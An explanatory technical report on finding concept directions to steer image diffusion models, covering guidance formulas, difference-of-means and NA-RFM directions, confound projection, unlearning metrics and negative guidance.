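# Finding concept directions for steering diffusion models without curated image datasets

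## What a concept direction is and where it acts in a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image over a series of small steps, usually to match a text prompt. To control the image, a user can rewrite the prompt, retrain the network, or steer it by changing its internal values while it runs. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and needs a concept direction, which is a vector in some space inside the model along which a chosen concept (a smile, an art style, nudity) becomes stronger or weaker in the image. The most direct way to find this vector is to compare images labelled as having the concept with images labelled as lacking it. These labelled sets cost money and often mix the concept with other features, and for some concepts nobody can collect them, so researchers have looked for ways to find the vector without them.

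*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) computes a style vector for the image model FLUX by comparing its activations on prompts with and without the style phrase. For the prompt "an elephant in cyberpunk style", subtracting the vector from the activations should produce a plain elephant, and adding it should give the image a stronger neon look. If the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, is kept fixed, the pose and framing should match those of the unsteered image. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows the effect of strengthening a style on a fast version of FLUX, using a prompt about a lady holding a polka-dot umbrella in a brick building. As the strength increases from 0 to 1, neon tones spread through the picture while the main content stays the same.

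### From noise to image

Training begins by spoiling images. Take a clean image x₀ and mix in Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε

At t = 0 the signal coefficient aₜ is 1 and the noise coefficient bₜ is 0. At the last timestep T almost no signal remains. (Most papers write α and β for these coefficients, but this report uses α for steering strength.) The network takes the noisy image xₜ, the timestep t and the prompt c, and learns to predict the noise that was added to the image. Its output is ε(xₜ, t, c).

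A guess at the noise is also a guess at the image. Solving the mixing equation for x₀ gives the denoised estimate:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ ε(xₜ, t, c)) / aₜ

This estimate exists at every step, so one can inspect or alter it long before the image is finished. It is vague early on. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) decoded it at step 6 of 28 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and in their examples the details they asked about were still blurred or absent.

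Generation is then a loop. Start from pure noise, predict the noise, compute x̂₀, mix a slightly smaller amount of noise back in, and repeat. In the deterministic sampler DDIM, which Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, use for their main experiments, one step reads

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁ x̂₀ + bₜ₋₁ ε(xₜ, t, c)

This sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the seed fixes the image, and any difference between two runs from the same seed comes from the intervention. Other samplers draw fresh noise at every step, so a fair comparison must also use the same draws in both runs. Wang and colleagues use 100 sampling steps, while Konovalova and colleagues use 28 with FLUX.1-dev and only 4 with FLUX.1-schnell, a version distilled for speed.

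Most large models run the denoising loop on a latent, a compressed version of the image that an encoder produces and a decoder turns back into pixels. Many newer models predict a velocity instead of the noise. They mix the clean image or latent x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε with t between 0 and 1, and the velocity u is the rate of change along that line, ε − x₀. The denoised estimate is then xₜ − t u. For a given noise schedule, simple algebra converts either kind of prediction into the other, so a steering method designed for one usually has a counterpart for the other.

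### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a model often follows its prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers drop the prompt at random, so the network also learns to predict noise for an empty prompt ∅. At each sampling step the sampler runs the network twice and extrapolates:

ε̃ = ε(xₜ, t, ∅) + w (ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, ∅))

The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the predicted noise, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the result goes past that prediction, and the prompt shows more strongly in the image.

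Guidance also interferes with steering. At guidance scale w, the final prediction is w times the conditional prediction plus 1 − w times the unconditional one. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) points out that these factors have opposite signs whenever w exceeds 1. At w = 4, a change in the conditional prediction is multiplied by 4, and a change in the unconditional prediction is multiplied by −3. If an edit shifts both predictions by the same amount, the net factor is 1, so guidance does not amplify the edit. A steering strength therefore means little unless one knows which of the two passes it applies to. Meral and colleagues fit separate vectors for each pass. FLUX.1-dev does not have this problem because distillation has folded guidance into a single pass.

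### The places where a direction can act

Guidance changes the noise prediction after the network computes it at each step. Negative prompts also change this prediction, as does the older classifier guidance, which adds the gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images and has to backpropagate through that classifier at every step. Editing the prediction requires no knowledge of the network's layers. The other places to edit are deeper in the model.

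**The text embedding.** A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors before any image computation. FLUX uses one vector per token from the language model T5 and a single pooled vector from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The pooled vector, combined with the timestep, modulates the normalisation and gating inside the transformer blocks. Konovalova and colleagues steer it alongside their main edit. Shifting the pooled vector takes little compute, but the shift carries no information about where in the picture the concept sits.

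**Cross-attention outputs.** In a U-Net, the older type of diffusion network, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. For each image patch, these layers compute a vector the same size as the patch's activation and add it to that activation. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers these outputs because prompt information enters only there, and it computes one concept vector per layer and denoising step. Its heatmaps for the character Snoopy suggest that this is a good place to steer. In one layer of SDXL, at the first denoising step, the Snoopy vector overlaps strongly with the activations of patches that later form Snoopy, but only weakly with those of any patch in images of Pikachu or a dog.

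**The h-space of a U-Net.** A U-Net passes the image through progressively coarser layers, then expands it again. The activations at the narrowest layer, taken over all timesteps, make up the h-space, which Kwon and colleagues proposed as a space for editing. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues subtracted the h-space activations of a non-smiling face from those of a smiling one. Adding a fifth of the difference to a third face made it smile. Random directions of the same length as their meaningful ones made only minor changes to the image, and larger steps in random directions ruined it, so a recognisable edit depends on the direction as well as the size of the change. The h-space does not hold the whole image, because skip connections carry information around the narrow layer. When Haas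 and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two samples, high-level traits such as gender changed places but the backgrounds stayed.

Within a sampling step, the edit can apply to the computation of x̂₀ alone or also to the noise that the step mixes back in. Kwon and colleagues edited only x̂₀, which strengthens the effect but requires two network passes per step. Haas and colleagues edit both terms, which requires only one pass.

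Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer that treats both image patches and prompt words as tokens. The two kinds of token run in parallel streams, throughout Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and at least in the early blocks of FLUX, and exchange information through joint attention. There is no separate cross-attention output to edit, so Konovalova and colleagues steer the output of the text stream instead. Each block adds an update R to its input X. Suppose a prompt without the concept has input X⁻ and update R⁻, and the same prompt with the concept has X⁺ and R⁺. The target is then X⁺ + R⁺. Correcting only the update gives X⁻ + R⁺, which differs from the target by X⁺ − X⁻. Correcting the block's output reaches the target exactly for that pair, and approximately when the correction is averaged over many pairs. In their tests, steering the output suppressed concepts at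 least about as well as editing the attention output, and damaged other concepts less.

Meral and colleagues found that adding constant vectors to this stream can reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. They took image models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning to raise an automatic score, such as one for rendering requested words legibly. They then froze the original version of each model and added the same few vectors to every token for every prompt. Across six image models, this recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the gain in score. Because the vectors don't depend on the prompt, the prompt-specific part of the improvement must come from the frozen network. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, most of the effect travels through what the image tokens take from the text tokens, which fits with Konovalova and colleagues' choice of the text stream. These gains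 are in general quality or skill rather than in a single named concept, so the result doesn't show how cleanly an added vector can isolate one concept.

### The edit, its sign and its size

Inside the network, nearly every method comes down to one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is an activation, v is the concept direction, and α is the steering strength. A positive α amplifies the concept, a negative α suppresses it, and zero has no effect. Papers on suppression often use an explicit minus sign and keep α positive.

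Choosing how strongly to steer is harder. Konovalova and colleagues found that stronger steering erased more of the unwanted content but also worsened image quality and the match to the prompt. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer the concept "Horses" with directions from sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries of features). A weak negative multiplier leaves horses in the picture, while a large one fills it with artefacts. They attribute the artefacts to activations moving outside the range that the rest of the network normally receives. The right strength also differs between images. Gaintseva and colleagues give the example of "an angry man" and "a furious man", which contain different amounts of anger and so need different amounts of subtraction, and the amount also varies between patches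 of one image.

Values of α can't be compared directly between papers, because each paper scales its direction differently. Haas and colleagues use a strength of 1/5 on a raw difference between two faces. Konovalova and colleagues use a base strength of 6 on the pooled text vector and reduce that strength according to how close the prompt is to the concept. Wang and colleagues give v unit length and multiply it by the length of the current activation, so their strength is a fraction of that length.

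### Data, computation and timing

A steering method involves three decisions: where to get the data, how to compute the vector from the data, and when to apply the vector during sampling. Descriptions of steering methods tend to mix these decisions together, but they are largely independent, and a method can be good at one and poor at another.

A concept direction can be computed from labelled photographs, pairs of prompts, the model's own output, or unlabelled activations. Meral and colleagues used the behaviour of a second, already tuned model. They compared two ways of computing vectors from the same pair of models, for the same places in the network. They took one set from the average difference between the two models' activations, and fitted the other so that the steered model's velocity predictions match those of the tuned model. For text rendering, the averaged vectors recovered 21.5%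 of the gain from tuning and the fitted ones 94.4%. The gap was smaller for human preference scores, at 61.0% against 90.8%, and there the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were mostly too short. Much of this literature uses averaging by default because it needs no training, but an averaged direction can fail even when the data is adequate.

The evidence on when a direction works is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested at which noise levels a linear classifier could tell CIFAR-10 classes apart from the activations of a U-Net fed with noised photographs. The classifier did little better than chance at high noise, but its accuracy passed 80% when there was almost no noise. Directions learned at low noise also lined up poorly with those learned at high noise, so Wang and colleagues apply their vector only in the middle and late part of the denoising loop and use a different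 correction before that. Konovalova and colleagues instead compute a vector at the first step, reuse it at all the others, and find that it works as well as a separate vector for each step. The results probably differ because this vector acts on text tokens, which carry the prompt from the start, whereas a heavily noised photograph has little left in it to classify. The concept probably matters too, since Yamamoto and colleagues could read layout, lighting and viewpoint from a model's activations early in the process, but could read textures, clothing and colours much better later on.

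### How researchers measure the result

A steering method has to change the concept and leave the rest alone, and no single number covers both.

**CLIP score** measures how similar an image and a text are in CLIP's shared embedding space. Researchers mostly use it to check that an image still fits its prompt. CLIP can also measure the concept itself. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* uses it to test whether an image matches a label naming the style better than the label "a picture of something". After a concept is suppressed, a lower CLIP score is ambiguous if the prompt asked for that concept, so Konovalova and colleagues compute the score on 5,000 everyday captions from the MS-COCO dataset.

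**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. A standard image classifier extracts features from each set, and a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ summarises them. The score is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), and lower is better. Because FID measures the overall look of a collection, it can't show whether a particular image kept its composition.

**DreamSim** is a learned measure of the distance between two images, tuned to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. For each method, Yamamoto and colleagues consider only the steering strengths that keep the average DreamSim distance from the unsteered images under a limit, then choose the one that succeeds most often. For Concept Sliders, an earlier steering method, the success rate is 16.8% under a limit of 0.3 and 75.8% under a limit of 0.5. A success rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless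 the accompanying image change is also reported.

For suppression the usual test is UnlearnCanvas, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built from 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, every one redrawn in 60 artistic styles. The evaluation uses 50 of the styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on these images and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles. A method then removes one target, say the Van Gogh style, and three percentages describe what happened:

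- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from prompts naming the target that the classifier does not assign to the target.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is how often the classifier still recognises the other concepts of the same kind, here the other styles.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same for concepts of the other kind, here the objects.

Zhang and colleagues compared nine removal methods. Four of them, all of which change the model's weights, did as follows on styles:

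| Method | UA | IRA | CRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| CA | 60.82% | 96.01% | 92.70% |

ESD and UCE have indistinguishable UA scores, but UCE lost more than half of the objects along with the style. Another weakness of UA is that it counts a ruined image as a success if the classifier labels it as something other than the target. When Zhang and colleagues used ESD to remove objects, the resulting images mostly had no identifiable object and tended to be classified as "Sea" or "Trees". To address this problem, Cassano and colleagues also have a vision-language model count visible artefacts. UA scores also cover only ordinary prompts, and all nine methods fell below 60% on prompts designed to bring the target back.

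Scores from different base models should not be ranked together. UnlearnCanvas scores come from a particular fine-tuned checkpoint and its classifiers. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reuses both, so its results can reasonably be compared with the table above, but results on SDXL Turbo or FLUX cannot. Base models differ in how often they draw the concept in the first place and in how well they follow prompts, and FID shifts with the reference images and sample size. Wang and colleagues ran the same recipe for ImageNet classes on two networks. The U-Net reached 75.8% target accuracy and an FID of 98, while the transformer reached 61.3% and 151.8. The transformer's accuracy was still a large improvement over the 12.9% it reached before they added the activation edit.

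## Computing a direction from labelled positive and negative images

Take some images that show the concept and some that don't, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. This recipe is the difference of means, and its use in the h-space of diffusion models goes back to Haas and colleagues. With n positive and n negative images, their formula is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

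Here hᵢ⁺ holds the h-space activations of the i-th positive image at every denoising step, and hᵢ⁻ holds those of the i-th negative image. So v is a stack of vectors, one per step, and the sampler adds each one at its own step. The main model is unconditional (it takes no prompt) and generates faces like those in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Its narrowest layer has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per step.

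How the images are paired doesn't affect v, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. But v isolates the concept only if the two sets match, on average, in everything else. With a single pair, v contains every difference between the two images, including jaw shape and background. Accidental differences shrink roughly as 1/√n as more pairs are added, so with 100 pairs they are about a tenth as large as with one. Adding images doesn't shrink a systematic difference between the sets.

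For smiles in h-space, the accidental part of the direction shrinks quickly with more labelled examples. Haas and colleagues computed smile vectors from increasing numbers of images and found that the edit changed little after the first few. When they used differences between starting noises instead of activations, they needed more than 200 examples for a similar result. They judged the results by eye, for one attribute, on faces that all appear in the same position in the frame, which is close to a best case.

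They also tried real photographs from BU3DFE, a dataset of 100 people who each pose with a neutral face and a range of expressions. A photograph has no sampling run to record, so they ran the deterministic sampler backwards from the photograph to noise (DDIM inversion) and stored the activations along the way. They used the most intense expressions as positives and the neutral faces as negatives. Since the same people appear in both sets, identity, age and gender cancel out. The resulting vectors gave generated faces the corresponding expressions, such as happiness or surprise. Few concepts have a dataset like this, because making one requires recruiting many people to pose.

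### Letting a classifier attach the labels

An easier variant needs no new photographs. Haas and colleagues generated faces with the model, then used an existing classifier to score each face on the 40 CelebA attributes and a second network to estimate head pose. For each attribute, they took the highest-scoring faces as positives and the lowest-scoring as negatives, and applied the same formula. This gave working directions for head rotation, smiling, gender, glasses and age. The directions can also be combined, so adding a pose vector and a smile vector turns the head and makes the face smile.

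The labels still exist, of course. Whoever trained the classifier paid for them, and the method can only reach concepts for which a classifier is available. Any quirk of the classifier also passes into the direction. If it gives its highest smile scores to brightly lit faces, the positive set will be brightly lit. (Haas and colleagues found other directions with no labels at all, but then a person has to look at each one and work out what it changes.)

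This variant is slow for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of the model's output, collecting 100 positives requires generating about 10,000 images. At 100 sampling steps per image, that takes about a million passes through the network.

### When the sets differ in more than the concept

Suppose two numbers describe each face: whether it smiles (1 or 0) and whether it belongs to a woman (1 or 0). All the positives smile and 80% are women, so their average is (1, 0.8). None of the negatives smile and 40% are women, so their average is (0, 0.4). The difference of means is (1, 0.4). Adding this vector to a face makes it smile and look more like a woman's.

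More images drawn in the same proportions would give the same answer. To fix it, Haas and colleagues subtract from the vector v₁ its projection onto the unwanted direction v₂:

v = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

In the example the gender direction is (0, 1). Its inner product with (1, 0.4) is 0.4, and subtracting 0.4 × (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), a pure smile vector. For several unwanted directions at once, they put these into the columns of a matrix V and project the original direction v₀ onto the space at right angles to all of them:

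v = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ] v₀

Finding the pure gender direction, (0, 1), requires gender labels as well as smile labels, and even those may not be enough. Suppose each set has 100 images, and the gender direction is computed from the same 200 faces. Of the 120 women 80 smile, and of the 80 men 20 smile, so the difference of means for gender is about (0.42, 1), which includes some smile. Projecting this out of (1, 0.4) gives about (0.71, −0.30), which makes faces smile and look more like men's. Relative to the smile component, the gender error is about as large as before, but in the opposite direction. A safer way to use the same labels is to take the difference of means between smiling and unsmiling women, do the same for men, and average the two differences, which gives (1, 0).

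Haas and colleagues measured the effect of projection for five attributes. They edited 100 random faces along each direction, repeated this with ten seeds, and used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed. The table gives the change in the intended attribute and in gender, before and after projection.

| Edit | Intended attribute, before → after | Gender, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
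| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.09 |
| Glasses | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.66 → 0.07 |
| Age | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 |
| Hat | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.66 → 0.02 |

Before projection, the smile, glasses and hat edits all changed gender more than they changed the intended attribute. After projection, the intended attribute changed most in every row, but other side effects remained. The age edit changed glasses by 0.40 before projection and 0.38 after, and the effect of the glasses edit on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. The kind of overshooting described above may explain part of this. The rest of the network is also non-linear, so two vectors at right angles inside it need not have independent effects on the picture.

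Projection can only remove a confound that someone has labelled. If most of the smiling faces were photographed outdoors and nobody labelled that, the vector will still encode daylight as well as smiling.

### Learning which differences separate the target

The difference of means has another weakness, even without a confound. It includes the full gap between the two averages, however widely individual images vary around them. Wang and colleagues tested it on the kuvasz, a large white dog breed and one of the thousand classes in the photo collection ImageNet. They subtracted the average activation over all photographs from the average over kuvasz photographs, and used the result to steer an unconditional ImageNet model. A classifier recognised only 6.2% of the generated images as kuvasz, and many showed much the same dog standing in profile. A direction from their own method, NA-RFM (noise-aligned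 Recursive Feature Machine), reached 30.5% with more varied poses. The kuvasz was the hardest of the four ImageNet classes they tested, so the gap between the methods may be smaller for other classes.

NA-RFM starts with real images, labelled positive if they show the target class and negative otherwise. Wang and colleagues add a small amount of noise to each image, pass the result through the diffusion network once, and record the activations of one layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the noise is about a fifth as strong as the signal.

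A Recursive Feature Machine then looks for the direction in these activations that best predicts the label. It works in a loop:

1. Measure the distance between two activations as d(h, h') = √((h − h')ᵀ M (h − h')), and turn it into a similarity exp(−γd), where γ sets how fast similarity falls off. In the first round M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Fit a function f that predicts an activation's label from its similarities to the training activations. This is kernel ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution.
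3. At each training activation hᵢ, compute the gradient gᵢ of f, the direction in which the predicted label rises fastest.
4. Replace M with the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over all training activations, and go back to the first step.

After five rounds, the top eigenvector of M becomes the concept direction. (For CIFAR-10, the direction combines the top three eigenvectors, and for faces the top five.) To see why the loop helps, suppose f changes only along one direction u. Every gradient is then a multiple of u, so M is a multiple of uuᵀ, and in the next round the distance depends only on position along u. If a dog's pose doesn't help to predict its breed, the loop gives pose less and less weight.

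Wang and colleagues analyse the case where both classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and find that the direction follows the difference of means weighted by that covariance. This weighting is usually written Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the shared covariance and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means. Suppose coat colour and pose are uncorrelated and each differs by 1 between the class averages, but within a class coat colour has variance 0.25 and pose has variance 4. The plain difference of means weights them equally, while the covariance-weighted direction gives coat colour a weight of 4 and pose a weight of 0.25.

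However, the loop can't be relied on to remove a confound, because it searches for features that help predict the label, and a confound is one of those features.

During sampling, Wang and colleagues amplify the effect of the edit as in classifier-free guidance. They run the network with and without the edit and move further along the difference between the two denoised estimates by a factor s, which is 2 on CIFAR-10 and between 4 and 12 on ImageNet. Each such step needs two passes through the network but no gradients.

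The edit has to act over many steps. On CIFAR-10, steering with the activation vector alone gave the right class 94.3% of the time when applied throughout sampling, 90.2% when applied only in the second half, and 24.2% when applied only in the first half. Steering only around the noise level at which the vector was learned gave 13.4%, hardly better than the 10% expected by chance.

The choice of layer matters too. For the airplane class, an edit in h-space, the network's narrow layer, reached 47.4%, while the same method one block earlier, at the end of the encoder, reached 97.9%. An edit at the earlier block passes through both the narrow layer and the skip connection around it. For faces, though, they steered the narrow layer, as Haas and colleagues had done.

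### Why high noise needs a separate correction

Wang and colleagues could barely read the class from heavily noised photographs (see the previous section). The added noise is independent of the photograph, so once it dominates, a direction learned from the activations would mostly reflect chance.

By contrast, a linear classifier correctly predicted the finished image's class about 35% of the time from activations recorded at the earliest steps of the model's own sampling runs. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the final image. One could therefore learn directions for the early steps from generated images, but recording 1,000 images over 100 steps takes 100,000 network passes, compared with 1,000 for noised photographs. The generated images must then be labelled, by a person or automatically.

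They avoid this with a correction in pixel space, called noise alignment. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the photographs of class c by their mean μ_c, the directions pⱼ in which they vary most, and the variance λⱼ along each direction. If the class really were a Gaussian with these statistics, the best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image x would be

D_c(x, σ) = μ_c + Σⱼ [λⱼ / (λⱼ + σ²)] ⟨pⱼ, x − μ_c⟩ pⱼ

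where σ is the noise level. The factor in square brackets decides how far to trust what x shows. For a component with variance 4, it is 0.94 at σ = 0.5 and only 0.04 at σ = 10. They compute the same guess, D_all, from the whole dataset, and add a multiple of D_c − D_all to the model's denoised estimate. At very high noise all the factors approach zero, and the correction becomes μ_c − μ_all. That is a difference of means again, taken on pixels, and it pushes the image towards the typical colours and layout of the class.

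How much noise alignment and the activation vector each contribute depends on the target. On CIFAR-10, noise alignment alone reached 80% accuracy with a poor FID of 120, the activation vector alone reached 94.8% with an FID of 40.3, and the two together reached 96.6% with an FID of 41.4. The best setting for ImageNet's tandem bicycle uses only the activation vector. The 98.4% that Wang and colleagues report for dark-haired men in the face experiments comes from noise alignment alone. They tuned the strengths separately for each target to get the headline figures.

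The boundary between low and high noise is fairly gradual. Accuracy held up well when the noise used for learning was up to twice as strong as the signal, and fell only modestly when it was five times as strong.

### Results and the number of images behind them

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compare NA-RFM with two other methods that use classifiers, classifier guidance and Training-Free Guidance (TFG). TFG can use a classifier trained on clean images, but at each step it must backpropagate through both that classifier and the diffusion network.

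| Method | Accuracy | FID | Time for 16 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NA-RFM | 96.6% | 41.4 | 6.2 s |
| Classifier guidance | 86.0% | 41.9 | 6.9 s |
| TFG | 77.1% | 73.9 | 101.7 s |

NA-RFM is 16 times as fast as TFG. Classifier guidance is nearly as fast as NA-RFM once its classifier has been trained, and its FID is practically the same, so NA-RFM's advantages over it are higher accuracy and less preparation. NA-RFM doesn't seem to achieve this accuracy by repeating a few easy images, because it scored 0.442 on a measure of how much of the real distribution the samples cover, compared with 0.430 for classifier guidance and 0.362 for TFG. Its accuracy was 96.5% and 97.2% when the same images were evaluated with two other classifiers.

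All three methods depend on labelled images, so the comparison shows how best to use labels and says nothing about doing without them. The sets were also large:

| Target | Labelled images | NA-RFM | TFG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 1,000 per class | 96.6% | 77.1% |
| Four ImageNet classes | 1,300 target and 8,900 other images per direction | 75.8% | 59.8% |
| Blond men | 9,000 blond and 8,000 black-haired faces; 10,000 men and 18,000 women | 68.4% | 46.7% |
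| Four bird species | 160 per species | 14.1% | 2.2% |

Individual ImageNet classes vary widely around the average, from 97.7% for the tandem bicycle to 30.5% for the kuvasz. Most of the kuvasz errors were near misses, with 71.1% of the images classified as the kuvasz or one of three other large, pale, fluffy breeds.

The face experiment has the same confound as the worked example, at full scale. In its data, 97% of the blond faces are women, so a direction for blond hair also makes a face more female. To generate blond men, who make up 1% of the data, Wang and colleagues add a direction for men and a direction for blond hair, each with its own strength. Existing classifiers provide the labels for both. This beat TFG by 21.7 points, but image quality was worse. The NA-RFM faces were further from real photographs than the TFG faces by the Kernel Inception Distance, which, like FID, compares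 two collections of images.

In the bird experiment, they steered the ImageNet model towards species that mostly had no class of their own in the model. It produced the right species 28.1% of the time for scarlet macaws, 21.5% for Lucifer hummingbirds, 3.9% for brown-headed cowbirds and 2.7% for fairy terns. The misses were often birds of a similar species. A vector can apparently push the model towards roughly the right kind of bird, but it is much harder to make the model produce fine detail that it hardly learned to draw.

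The table doesn't show whether the small sets caused the low bird scores, because the targets also differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues ran no test that varies the number of examples for one target. The lay summary of *General and Efficient Steering of Unconditional Diffusion Models* describes a user with only a few example images of the target, but the smallest sets in the experiments have 160 images per class. There is little other evidence on how many examples are needed. Haas and colleagues needed only a few for a smile. *Balancing Act* (2024), which steers h-space with linear attribute classifiers to balance the attributes of generated images, gives the number needed as a few thousand labelled examples. These figures are for different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. For an unfamiliar concept, though, nobody can predict whether 20 images will be enough or 2,000 will be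 needed.

Using more images of the two extremes also won't help if the path between them is curved. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) found that in FLUX, the activations for intermediate states, such as wavy hair, lie off the straight line between those for straight and coily hair.

### What makes labelled sets expensive

The most obvious drawback of this method is that labelled images of rare concepts are hard to get. Wang and colleagues could steer towards a fairy tern because somebody had already sorted nearly 90,000 photographs into 525 bird species. For a concept that no dataset covers, a person has to find the positive images one by one or generate images in bulk, which may never produce the concept.

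Each confound that a researcher wants to remove requires another set of labels, and the labelled images must include unusual combinations of attributes, which can be scarce. If blond men make up 1% of a collection of 30,000 faces, there are about 300 images of them, and specifying a third attribute might reduce that to a handful.

For a harmful concept, the positive set consists of harmful images. To compute a direction for graphic violence this way, someone has to collect, view and store violent images. Collecting sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary research group can't build that set. Privacy poses a similar problem, because a person who wants a model to stop drawing their face would first have to hand over more photographs of it.

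Minimal pairs would remove most confounds, since everything except the concept would cancel, as it does with the posed expressions in BU3DFE. But such pairs are rare. Nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment with and without rain, whereas adding or removing the word "rainy" in a prompt takes a second. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, call minimal image pairs "much harder to curate" than text pairs. They made 100 image pairs per concept with image-editing models, checked every pair by hand and redid fewer than 5%.

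### When images are still the better source

Labelled images make sense for models that can't be prompted with text, such as the face model that Haas and colleagues edited and most of the networks in the NA-RFM experiments. They also make sense when the labels already exist, as in many scientific collections.

Computing a direction from labelled images is more interesting for properties that people can see but seldom write down. Image models learn the meaning of words from captions, which describe what is in a picture much more often than how the camera was set. Wang and colleagues chose depth of field, which is how sharply the subject stands out from a blurred background. They learned a direction from about 600 photographs with a shallow depth of field and about 600 with a deep one, then applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 as it generated images from ordinary captions. Across 100 images from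 25 captions, background sharpness fell by 27.6%, and the ratio of foreground to background sharpness rose from 2.25 to 2.58.

The effect is real but moderate. Based on the averages they report, the foreground seems to have lost about a sixth of its sharpness too, so the vector partly blurs the whole picture. They also compared the steered images only with unsteered ones. They didn't test the obvious alternative, a prompt that asks for a blurred background, so it is unclear how much better the vector computed from 1,200 photographs did than a prompt would have.

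## Guidance away from a concept using a prompt or unwanted examples alone

The recipes in the previous section for suppressing a concept require images both with and without it. Images without it are awkward to collect because they have to represent everything else the model can generate. Several methods change the sampling equation so that they need only a prompt naming the unwanted concept or some images showing it.

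In this section, c is the unwanted concept, p(x) is the probability that the model produces image x, and p(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept. The sampler normally uses the noise prediction ε(xₜ, t), and ε(xₜ, t, c) is the prediction for a prompt that names c.

### Negative prompts

The simplest way to exclude a concept is to write, for example, "without trees" in the prompt, but this often has the opposite effect. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models draw the named thing more often with such a prompt than with the plain one.

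Sign-flipped guidance works better. Classifier-free guidance moves the prediction towards a prompt, so reversing the sign moves it away:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, t) − α (ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t))

Users mostly encounter this method as the negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. The sampler then computes ε(c) + w (ε(prompt) − ε(c)). Setting w = 1 + α gives the formula above, with ε(prompt) as the ordinary prediction.

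The push continues even after the concept has gone. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets corresponds to the gradient of log p(c | x), so the sampler follows the gradient of log p(x) − α log p(c | x). If two images have a 1% and a 0.1% chance of showing the concept, both are practically free of it, but at α = 1 the formula gives the second ten times the weight. The sampler therefore keeps moving towards images that look least like the concept, even if they are poor images.

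*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) measures this on a toy problem where every probability is known exactly. The "images" are three-dimensional points drawn from 12 clusters, and the sampler has to avoid 3 of those clusters. The paper reports the leak, which is the average p(c | x) of the samples, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the samples would have to move to match the correct distribution. Without guidance, the leak is 0.253 and the distance is 3.6. Sign-flipped guidance at α = 1 reduces the leak to 0.018 but raises the distance to 20.5. At α = 3, the leak is zero to three decimals, but half of the samples lie far from every cluster the sampler was supposed to keep.

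### Deciding where and how hard to push

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to apply the push only where the image needs it. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write it as

ε̂ = ε_cfg − γ ⊙ (ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, ∅))

Here ε_cfg is the usual prediction with classifier-free guidance, ∅ is the empty prompt, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. γ has a separate value for each element of the latent, which is zero unless denoising is moving that element towards the unsafe concept.

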